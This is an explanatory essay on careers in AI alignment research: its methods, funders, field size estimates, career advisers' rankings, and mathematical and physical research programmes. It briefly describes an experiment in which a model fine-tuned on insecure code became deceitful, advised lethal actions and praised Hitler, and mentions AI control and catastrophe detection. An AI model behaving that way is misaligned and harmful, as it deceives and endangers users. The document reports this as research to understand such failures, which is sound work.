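# Careers in AI alignment research for quantitatively trained people, and whether talent or money limits the field

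## What is alignment research, and how many people do it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, which also includes testing systems for dangerous abilities, studying their inner workings and containing them when they misbehave. Most alignment researchers trained in mathematics, physics, computer science, engineering or another quantitative subject, and many believe the field lacks suitable people more than it lacks money. Testing that belief requires knowing what the work is, who pays for it and roughly how many people do it.

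Much of the evidence comes from organisations that are involved in the field themselves. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice aimed at social impact and runs a job board. MATS is a large mentored research fellowship in AI safety that also publishes studies of what employers need. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

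### What counts as alignment

Researchers have not settled on what "aligned" means. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists six definitions from the literature and then mostly avoids the word. In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. In 2020, Andrew Critch distinguished this from "impact aligned", which describes an AI that succeeds in doing so. A tax assistant that tries to prepare a correct return but relies on a repealed rule is intent aligned but not impact aligned, and few people would call fixing it alignment research. Under Joe Carlsmith's much stricter 2022 definition, a "fully aligned" system shows no unintended behaviour caused by faulty objectives, whatever physically possible input it receives. No finite set of tests could establish that, which helps explain why some researchers want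 proofs, or a way to inspect the system's internals, as well as good test results.

Some technical AI safety research directly tries to align models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is then rewarded for the kind they rate highly. This may stop working once models produce output that people can no longer judge, so other researchers work on "scalable oversight". One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a human decides which is more truthful. Interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and tends to do) help show whether these methods have worked. AI control is less directly about alignment, since it aims to prevent harm even from a model with bad goals and can succeed without aligning the model.

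### Three pieces of research

An alignment experiment can be simple in outline. In one that 80,000 Hours describes, researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on examples of computer code with security holes. The model then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code. It told users to do things that would kill them, was deceitful, and expressed admiration for Hitler. Most of the labour in a study like this goes into assembling the examples, running the training, writing unrelated questions and scoring the answers. A careful team also repeats the training with secure code, to check that the security holes, not the extra training, caused the behaviour. 80,000 Hours takes the result to illustrate how little anyone understands about where such behaviour comes from. Others have called it good news, because if training a model to do its job badly gives it bad objectives, training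 it to do its job well may push it towards good ones.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* includes among its examples an attempt to find a language model's "latent knowledge" without supervision, that is, without people first labelling statements as true or false. The researcher writes each yes-or-no question as a statement and its negation, feeds both to the model, and records the activations, which are the values the network's layers compute along the way. The researcher then fits a simple function *p* that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The fit is guided only by consistency, meaning that *p*(statement) + *p*(negation) should be about 1 and the two values should not both be one half. If the fitted function separates true statements from false ones, the activations carry information about truth that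 the model's answers may not reveal. The method's weakness is that truth is not the only property that flips when a statement is negated, so the function may be tracking a different one.

*Discovering agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, is one of the examples of theoretical research listed by 80,000 Hours. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A chess program counts as an agent because it would play differently if it were retrained under altered rules. A falling stone does not, because it falls the same way whatever it is about to hit. The paper expresses this definition using causal models, in which arrows between variables show what influences what. The mathematical task is to prove that a procedure for analysing interventions on those variables finds the agents that fit the definition, and to state the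 assumptions the proof needs. This work does not require training a model, and its results could apply to systems that do not exist yet. The difficulty comes later, in showing that a real system meets the assumptions.

### Kinds of work and kinds of role

The first two examples are empirical research, in which people experiment on existing models. The third is theoretical research, which is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make future systems safe. 80,000 Hours treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Empirical work involves a lot of programming and machine-learning engineering. Theorists look for properties that a safe algorithm should have, then design algorithms with those properties or ways to check for them. Many spend much of their time proving theorems or building new mathematical frameworks. Mathematicians will find fewer jobs in theory, particularly if they don't yet direct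 their own research. According to 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit jobs are mainly at one small organisation, the Alignment Research Center, and most of the other junior positions are probably PhD places at universities.

The other distinction is between research leads and research contributors. Leads propose projects, set direction and manage a team, while contributors carry out the research and, in empirical work, are often software engineers. In the insecure-code experiment, the lead suspects that narrow training might have broad effects and works out which comparison would test this, and the contributor builds the datasets and gets the training to run. 80,000 Hours says that contributors on empirical projects need to be very good programmers, while leads need a better theoretical understanding and more "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and drop bad ones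 without constant guidance. At a university, the lead is usually a professor, who also teaches. A field can have plenty of people for one role and very few for the other, so saying only that it "needs researchers" is not very informative.

### Who employs them, and who pays

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their safety researchers out of revenue and investors' money. Their researchers can work on models that outsiders have not seen, with far more computing power than most other employers can afford. Some start-ups also rely on investment, including Goodfire, which works on interpretability.

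Nonprofits depend mainly on philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving is their largest funder. They include Redwood Research, known for AI control, and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. University groups combine university money with grants from public bodies and foundations. 80,000 Hours guesses that these groups pay less than companies or nonprofits do.

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would formally authorise the American centre with a budget of $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (June 2026).

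### The headcount of 2025

The usual reference for the size of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a September 2025 post that updates his 2022 estimate. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. He searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and added data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. He estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, and calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". He then totalled the estimates for each year since 2010 and fitted curves to the totals.

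In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical FTEs and 100 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2025 is 604 technical FTEs across 67 active organisations, corrected from 620 because Apart Research had been counted twice. Non-technical work adds about 500, for a total near 1,100. An exponential curve fitted the technical totals best, with FTEs growing 21% a year and doubling roughly every three and a half years.

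Sorted by employer, McAleese's list has about 90 people at AI companies, 130 in university groups, 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 330 at nonprofits and start-ups. The organisations that McAleese classifies under theoretical research, agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) or provably safe AI have about 13 active staff in total. There are certainly theorists under other labels, especially in universities, but there are very few jobs in pure theory.

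The growth rate is less reliable than the headcount. McAleese gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 safety researchers in 2010 as well as in 2025. His totals therefore change only when organisations open or close, not when existing ones hire. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such work, where the model has about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. It is also uncertain whether the field doubled between 2022 and 2025, because the 2022 figure of 300 comes from an older and shorter list. The organisations on the new list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 385 people at their present size, so some of the apparent doubling probably comes from a more thorough search.

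### What the count misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, made the most damaging objection. He argued that McAleese had counted the people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who work on safety more or less full time without using the label, and many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. The list also gives his own centre 10 people, while he counted about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff. McAleese accepted the main point and said that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. 80,000 Hours likewise says that much relevant academic work, such as research on interpretability or adversarial examples, doesn't explicitly mention existential risk.

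McAleese also overcounts in places. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS, which exists largely to train other researchers. On the non-technical side, McAleese lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question. The overcount in the technical figure is small, and the omissions look larger.

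The biggest gap may be inside the AI companies. McAleese counts 85 people there: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A Bloomberg column from March 2026, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives a much higher count. The companies had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI.

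Part of the difference comes from definitions. Glass.ai counted people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and participants in bug-bounty schemes. Many of them would not call themselves alignment researchers. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, though none gave its own numbers. Anthropic said that safety work ran through all its key teams. A company criticized for neglecting safety has an obvious reason to say that the estimates are too low, but it may also be right.

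### A defensible range

Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count for the whole field in 2026, so any current estimate has to start from his. Replacing his 85 company researchers with Glass.ai's 373 raises the technical total from 604 to about 890. A reader of his post noticed that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, as one would expect if people enter the dataset long after they enter the field. The reader inferred that the current count was 50 to 100% too low, which would put the total at roughly 900 to 1,200. This inference is shaky, since McAleese attributed part of the upward revision to his change of method. Both corrections are rough, but they have different weaknesses and both suggest that 604 is too low.

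For late 2025, 600 people is a reasonable floor for technical AI safety, and 900 to 1,200 is more likely. Another year of 21% growth would bring the number to between 700 and 1,500 in late 2026, probably in the upper half of that range. The number could be higher, because these estimates leave out most academics who don't use the safety label. 80,000 Hours cites the 1,100 total when it argues that the field is neglected, but considers that total a likely undercount. It guesses that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, which is compatible with the range here because its guess also covers governance and risks other than AI systems seeking power.

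None of these figures is for alignment alone. McAleese gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 of his Anthropic researchers count as interpretability and everyone at the AI Security Institute counts as evaluations, whatever they work on. Anyone who says there are a thousand alignment researchers is using a figure for all of technical AI safety. The number working on alignment in the narrower sense must be smaller, but these counts don't show how much smaller.

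## How do career advisers rank alignment research, and on what grounds?

Career advisers care about the size of the field because they treat a small field as a reason to join it. 80,000 Hours makes a detailed public case for technical AI safety as a career, and the case rests on a general method, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out. The method estimates how much good one more person would do by multiplying three things:

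good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ increase in resources) × (increase in resources ÷ extra person)

Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how few people or dollars already go toward the problem. One recruit adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.1% to a field of 1,000. Personal fit is a bonus added afterwards for problems that suit a particular reader.

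Each factor gets a score on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times the impact, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. For example, if solving alignment hypothetically cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points (16 points), doubling the effort solved 1% of the problem (4 points), and 100 people worked on it (8 points), the total would be 28. One more person would then lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points (10 × 1% ÷ 100). With 1,000 people, the total would be 26 and the reduction from one more person would be a tenth as large. 80,000 Hours calls such figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

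Doubling the number of people working on a problem lowers its score by 0.6 points. Two people who disagree about whether doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem or 0.1% will score it two points apart. The case for alignment research therefore depends much less on headcounts than on guesses about how large the risk is and whether research reduces it, and there is far less data on the risk or the effect of research than on headcounts.

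Headcount may not be the right measure of neglect. When staff and spending give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours' rule is to use the lower one. A thousand staff score 6. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and that amount scores a little under 5. By this rule, AI safety is about a quarter as neglected as its headcount suggests. Part of the gap exists only because the scoring table treats one worker as equivalent to $100,000 a year, while many people in this field cost much more.

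### The review of technical AI safety

80,000 Hours makes its case without such scores in its review of the career. On scale, it believes that future AI systems could pursue aims nobody intended and carry out plans that take away humanity's influence over its own future. On solvability, it calls the problem "moderately tractable" but says this is highly uncertain. A useful solution would have to leave AI systems able to compete with less safe ones and keep working as the systems improved, but the field is young and new research directions keep appearing. 80,000 Hours also thinks that research leads probably have more impact than contributors in general, but that how well a person suits the role matters most.

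80,000 Hours rates alignment research "Recommended" and says that for someone well suited to it, the career "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". This leaves open how many readers are well suited. 80,000 Hours also describes the review as the product of a "medium-depth investigation". It lists four main drawbacks: a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get, the work requires a strong quantitative background, solutions might be very difficult to find, and the work risks doing harm. Researchers also disagree so much about what could work that anyone in the field will probably meet people who think their project is useless.

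In August 2026, 80,000 Hours still supported the review's claim that the field is "highly neglected" with a 2022 estimate of around 300 people. In the 2023 version, it wrote that it thought there "are" only around 300. It has since changed the wording to "we estimated in 2022", which is accurate, but kept the conclusion. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, its 2026 review of careers in recruiting and training people for AI safety, gives a 2025 figure of over a thousand people working full time on risks from advanced AI, though that includes non-technical work.

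### What happens to the argument when the field grows

How much this matters depends on how progress rises with effort. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended that rule for research fields that contain many different problems, because people solve the easy and valuable ones first and leave the harder ones. He cites drug development, where new approvals in the United States have been roughly linear over time while spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. If the same rule holds for AI safety, a field that grows 21% a year makes steady progress, but it has to keep growing to maintain that pace.

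If progress is *P* = *k* ln *N* + *c*, where *N* is the number of researchers and *k* measures how strongly progress responds to effort, then one more person adds *k* ln((*N* + 1)/*N*), which is very nearly *k*/*N*. That is *k*/300 in a field of 300 people, and almost exactly half as much, *k*/604, with McAleese's figure of 604 for 2025.

This result depends only on the ratio between the two headcounts, so if both counts miss the same proportion of researchers, the errors cancel. They probably don't cancel fully, because the 2022 list is shorter. The table shows how much one more person adds in 2025, as a share of what the same person would have added in 2022, under different assumptions. The last column uses a square root instead of the logarithm.

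| Researchers in 2022 and 2025 | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 300 and 604 (McAleese's estimates) | 50% | 70% |
| 385 and 604 (fuller list for 2022) | 64% | 80% |
| 300 and 1,200 (high estimate for 2025 only) | 25% | 50% |

Cotton-Barratt includes the square root because he expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field's life, when returns may be higher and lower, respectively, than it predicts. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress. Still, alignment research is a young field by most standards, so on this evidence a loss of half is more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

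Newcomers might add more than 1/*N* implies for two other reasons. First, the rule assumes a fixed stock of problems, but if every generation of AI models brings new behaviour to study, *k* rises along with *N*. Second, a deadline would strengthen the case for joining. In most fields somebody else would eventually do the same research, so, as Cotton-Barratt points out, an extra researcher mostly brings results forward. If powerful AI arrives before others do that research, late results may be worth very little, which makes it more valuable to get them sooner.

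It might seem that the rule can't apply to alignment at all, because a method that nearly works may be almost worthless. Cotton-Barratt has argued that expected returns are often logarithmic even for a single problem, provided nobody knows how hard it is. To see why, suppose that the effort required lies somewhere between *a* and *b* person-years, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. After *R* person-years, the chance of having solved the problem is ln(*R*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*). That is a logarithm again, although the actual progress comes in one jump. (*R* is all the effort so far, not this year's headcount, but in a field growing at a constant rate the two rise together.)

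The most serious problem in the other direction is that the formula treats researchers as interchangeable. A newcomer who needs supervision takes up an experienced researcher's time before adding to the field. If supervisors are scarce, one more junior researcher adds less than *k*/*N* and one more supervisor adds more. A single *N* for everybody also doesn't show the imbalance between research and other roles. The people who run Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that develop AI safety talent, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 but only around 300 people for other work, according to 80,000 Hours.

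The real *N* may also be much higher than anyone has counted. In the same review, 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, with nearly 1,000 former participants in full-time AI safety jobs. That is close to McAleese's total for the whole field, technical and non-technical. The field is probably larger than his list, and BlueDot probably also uses a generous definition of an AI safety job.

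For an individual, these corrections matter much less than personal fit. 80,000 Hours claims that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median performer. Even if they have only three times as much, being unusually good at the work would more than make up for having joined after the field doubled. The 2022 estimate was also uncertain. 80,000 Hours gave a 90% confidence interval of 76 to 536 people, and the two ends of that range give answers that differ by a factor of seven.

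### How the ranking has changed

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In its older review of AI safety research, it recommended a machine-learning PhD as the usual first step and said that the main need was for people able to use the available funding. The 2023 review gave much more detail on engineering and other routes in, but it had the same "best way for you" verdict and the same medium depth. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours listed technical research first on its menu of high-impact paths, just ahead of AI governance and policy.

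The bigger change in 2025 was that 80,000 Hours itself decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff explained that they thought AGI could plausibly arrive soon, that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed, and that they were in a position to help. They now believed that most of the very best ways to have an impact through a career involved AI, though they did not think everyone should work on it. The announcement did not single out technical research.

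By June 2026 other kinds of work had moved ahead, at least in emphasis. On 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, a page with more than 20 guides, six paths have the label "Key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance, which connects technical expertise with policy

The page lists technical safety research, AI security and AI policy without the label. Most of the unlabelled paths are in alphabetical order, so their position doesn't indicate their rank. In the 80,000 Hours menu from the same month, governance comes before technical research, and fieldbuilding and security come after it. This order is weak evidence of rank, because a menu has to list its items in some order.

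The verdicts in the individual reviews don't settle the ranking either. 80,000 Hours rates technical research, fieldbuilding and grantmaking all as "Recommended", and says of each that it may be the best path for someone well suited to it, so that sentence in the technical review doesn't put technical research first. It describes only the newer reviews, on fieldbuilding and grantmaking, as in-depth investigations. It also makes a stronger claim for fieldbuilding, reporting that leaders across the field broadly agree that many people in direct roles, including technical ones, should be doing fieldbuilding instead.

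80,000 Hours seems to still think highly of technical research, but no longer to think that it is where one more suitable person is most needed. That fits its complaint about the shortage of managers, and its *Scaling organisations making AI go well* urges people with senior management experience to apply for advice. It fits less well with the lack of a "Key bottleneck" label on research management, the job that would relieve the shortage most directly.

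### Other advisers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, put "research and engineering on AI safety" first in a list of especially valuable jobs on his blog, Cold Takes. He said the work required technical ability but not necessarily a background in AI. Information security came next, then other roles at AI companies, then government and the think tanks that advise it. Karnofsky expected his views to change a lot from year to year, so the list isn't good evidence about which jobs are most valuable in 2026.

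*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, is closer to 80,000 Hours' recent view. The author encourages people to consider careers in bringing new talent into the field, and believes that a number of colleagues agree.

All three sources assume that AI risk deserves priority. For someone who doesn't yet share that view, an adviser that still compares causes can be more useful than another ranking of jobs within AI safety. 80,000 Hours has planned little or no research on careers outside AI since 2025, but it named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers among the organisations that continue to give broader or different advice.

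### How independent is the ranking?

The advisers who rate this work highly have close ties to the people who fund and do it. Coefficient Giving created the first version of the framework that 80,000 Hours uses and is the organisation's largest funder. The same Coefficient Giving team has funded MATS and BlueDot Impact. Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton and Rohin Shah, who reviewed 80,000 Hours' article on technical research before publication, have all worked in AI safety. The grantmaking review draws on interviews with Coefficient Giving staff, and its author used to work there.

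80,000 Hours discloses these connections, which are hard to avoid in a field where so few people know the work. They don't show that the ranking is wrong, but they make agreement between Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources would be. Grantmaking and fieldbuilding, which the funder says it needs, now have the "Key bottleneck" label. One would expect this if funding had influenced the ranking, but also if the funder were simply right about the shortages. 80,000 Hours also counts itself as a fieldbuilding organisation, so in that review it is recommending its own line of work.

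The advice has probably shaped who is in the field. In a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, 66 of 329 respondents (20%) named 80,000 Hours, without prompting, among their top four influences. Only university groups ranked higher, at 25%. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that respondents may have been more inclined to think of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds, because it ran the survey, and that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Even so, some of the people in the field whom advisers consult about which careers matter are there because they took the advisers' earlier advice.

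Critics of the 2025 change also complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the choice between causes as settled. Arden Koehler, replying for the organisation, argued that people who want to do good have always had to choose a more immediate goal to aim at. Jess Binksmith, also of 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make its views more transparent. Both replies are fair but incomplete. Readers who know about the focus can allow for it, but they can no longer expect 80,000 Hours to investigate the alternatives in the same depth.

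### Could the career do harm?

In its technical review, 80,000 Hours calls the possibility of doing harm the most important drawback. Researchers sometimes believe that a rival approach to safety will increase the danger. 80,000 Hours also thinks the best way to become a good machine-learning engineer is to work as one, probably at a leading AI company, but a newcomer who does this may spend years making AI more capable before doing any safety research. Safety work at a company can have the same effect, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

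Karnofsky likewise attached "major pros and cons" to other jobs at AI companies. 80,000 Hours recommends thinking carefully about each such job, reading the anonymous expert advice it has collected, and talking to its advisers, but it doesn't tell people to refuse these jobs. In its 2025 announcement, it added that people in positions where they could do a lot of accidental harm need to keep steadily in mind the good they are trying to do. This is hard for newcomers, who have to judge a question on which experienced researchers disagree.

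The framework can't account for harm, because all its factors are positive and a logarithmic score cannot represent a negative effect. Any adjustment for harm has to be made separately. If there is a one-in-five chance that a person's work does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, the expected benefit falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That 40% loss is nearly as large as the loss from the doubling of the field, and with a one-in-two chance the expected benefit would be zero.

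Some critics think that AI safety as a whole has done more harm than good. 80,000 Hours gives two of their reasons: the field may have sped up AI progress by drawing attention to its economic potential, and it may have made political cooperation harder by linking AI safety with liberal politics. It replies that anyone who believes most current work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid fieldbuilding, or could support only the parts that seem beneficial. It also argues that recruiting people seldom backfires, because most people think harder about their options and tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them. This second argument is about bad advice to individuals, so it doesn't answer the claim that well-advised, capable people have collectively sped AI up.

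### What if the risk is smaller?

The scale of a problem multiplies every other factor, so a person who thinks the danger is a tenth as large should expect a tenth of the benefit. Values matter just as much. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, and its scoring table treats a 1% reduction in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and invites readers with other values to define scale differently. In its technical review, it says a person might have more impact elsewhere if the best arguments against AI being a pressing problem are right. A reader who starts from other estimates can therefore reject the ranking without finding a mistake in the reasoning.

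In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in the announcement of its new strategy to "within the next decade". It explained that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period more than half of the probability. One forum user, untanglerfish, had asked the organisation to commit in advance to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated level or if models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it set no such thresholds. A delay of a few years weakens the case for working only on AI more than the case for technical research, since 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, when most of its staff expected AGI to take much longer.

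## What do mathematics, physics, computer science and statistics contribute?

Personal fit depends partly on the skills someone already has. Each subject below teaches a skill that alignment researchers use, but some of these skills have come much closer than others to changing an AI model that people use every day. The most mathematical work is usually the furthest from doing so.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

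Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists learn to turn a vague idea into an exact definition, then look for cases where the definition fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organization with most of the nonprofit theory jobs, has spent several years working this way on an idea about guessing. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a program could make good guesses about statements nobody can prove, as mathematicians often do.

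The first example in "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number *N*, roughly one integer in ln *N* is prime. If the primality of *x* is independent of that of *x* + 2, both are prime with probability 1/ln²*N*, so there should be about *N*/ln²*N* pairs below *N*. For a million, this gives about 5,200. Multiplying the two probabilities relies on the "presumption of independence", which a newly noticed connection can overturn. For example, every prime *x* above 2 is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other divisors lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%, to 6,900. The true number is 8,169. Most of the remaining error comes from using the density of primes at a million for all the smaller numbers, where primes are more common.

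The same reasoning about *x* and *x* + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive integers is even. A program that guesses in this way needs a rule for revising its guess when somebody points out a connection between the numbers. Christiano and colleagues call such a program a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof.

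They listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses, and repeating an argument should not change its guess. These properties are harder to satisfy than they look. Suppose an estimator always guesses the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. Each of the four products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) is also 0 or 1, so the estimator guesses one half for each, and the guesses add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products must be 1, so their sum is 1.

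In 2022, the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they didn't expect every valid argument to improve a guess. Correcting the twin-prime estimate only for oddness, for instance, would double it, although all the corrections together raise it by just 30%. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if the arguments it has already received imply that its guess is 3 too low on average, the guess should have been 3 higher.

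This matters for AI safety because some failures are too rare to find by testing. Suppose a developer has a "catastrophe detector", a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if acting on that output would be catastrophic. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If researchers can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three rates to get a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas finding one catastrophe by random testing would take around 10¹⁸. The estimate is reliable only if the conditions really are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

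ARC now works on a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every neural network should have an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, though ARC admits that it has no formal definition of the word. ARC wants a full explanation that a program can use, and doesn't expect people to be able to read it. Most interpretability researchers want a partial account of a network that a person can follow.

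ARC has proved one case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with weights set at random. They wanted to estimate its average output over random inputs without running the network. For a single neuron, this is a textbook calculation. If the neuron's input *z* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is max(*z*, 0), then its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

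This is difficult because neurons in one layer share inputs, so their outputs are related, and because the distributions are no longer exactly normal after the first layer. Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input. It updates them with an exact rule at each multiplication by a weight matrix and with a polynomial approximation at each activation function. At the end, it reads off the mean. If it tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n*, the squared error shrinks like 1/*n*^*K*.

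For an error of size *ε*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² if *ε* is small enough. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its error was under 30% with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples need. A sample of that size would almost always miss such events.

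None of this has made a deployed model safer. The guarantees in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), cover only untrained networks, which don't do anything useful, and the structure that training adds is what makes a real model hard to predict. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling at the width tested. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, expects the inductive step to be much harder, and says that training frontier models with such methods is a long way off. In an earlier ARC project, the subject of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that look inside a model also beat naive sampling, but the team has since moved to simpler networks.

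In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, researcha Mike Winer writes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still needs a way to spot structure as training creates it, a way to handle real users' inputs, and a mathematical statement of what the model should be aligned to. He says that ARC has no non-trivial example of encoding structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

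Mathematicians can contribute to this programme before they know much about AI. The Alignment Research Center says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, and that machine learning experience helps but is not required. In *Researcher (expression of interest)*, it invites applicants whether or not they have worked on alignment. Winer would like to hand self-contained problems to academics, with one extending the method to transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and another working on Turing machines. Outsiders can also try to improve the algorithms in a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000, which the center launched in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

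These newcomers usually lack a sense of which theorem would matter. Winer thinks that deciding what to align a model to is the most neglected part of the agenda, because few people have both the strong grasp of ARC's methods and the decent knowledge of the wider field that it requires.

### Physics and geometry

Physicists use a few large-scale quantities to describe systems with too many parts to follow one by one. Singular learning theory applies this approach to neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with tools from algebraic geometry, and its central quantity has the same form as the free energy of statistical physics.

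The theory begins with redundancy among a network's weights. If the output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Real networks have many such redundancies, so the number of weights is a poor measure of a network's complexity. Statisticians call a model "singular" if different parameter settings can give the same behaviour, or if small changes in some directions have no first-order effect on its predictions.

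Suppose a Bayesian statistician weighs every possible setting *w* of the weights by how well it fits *n* examples. The total weight is

*Z* = ∫ exp(−*nL*(*w*)) *φ*(*w*) d*w*,

where *L* is the average loss (the error per example) and *φ* is the prior, the weight given to each setting before seeing any data. The free energy is *F* = −log *Z*, so a region of settings with low free energy receives a large share of the belief. For large *n*, Watanabe's theorem, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states in full, gives

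*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*,

with *L* now the loss at the best setting, plus smaller terms. The first part penalises bad fit and the second penalises complexity. The number *λ* is the learning coefficient.

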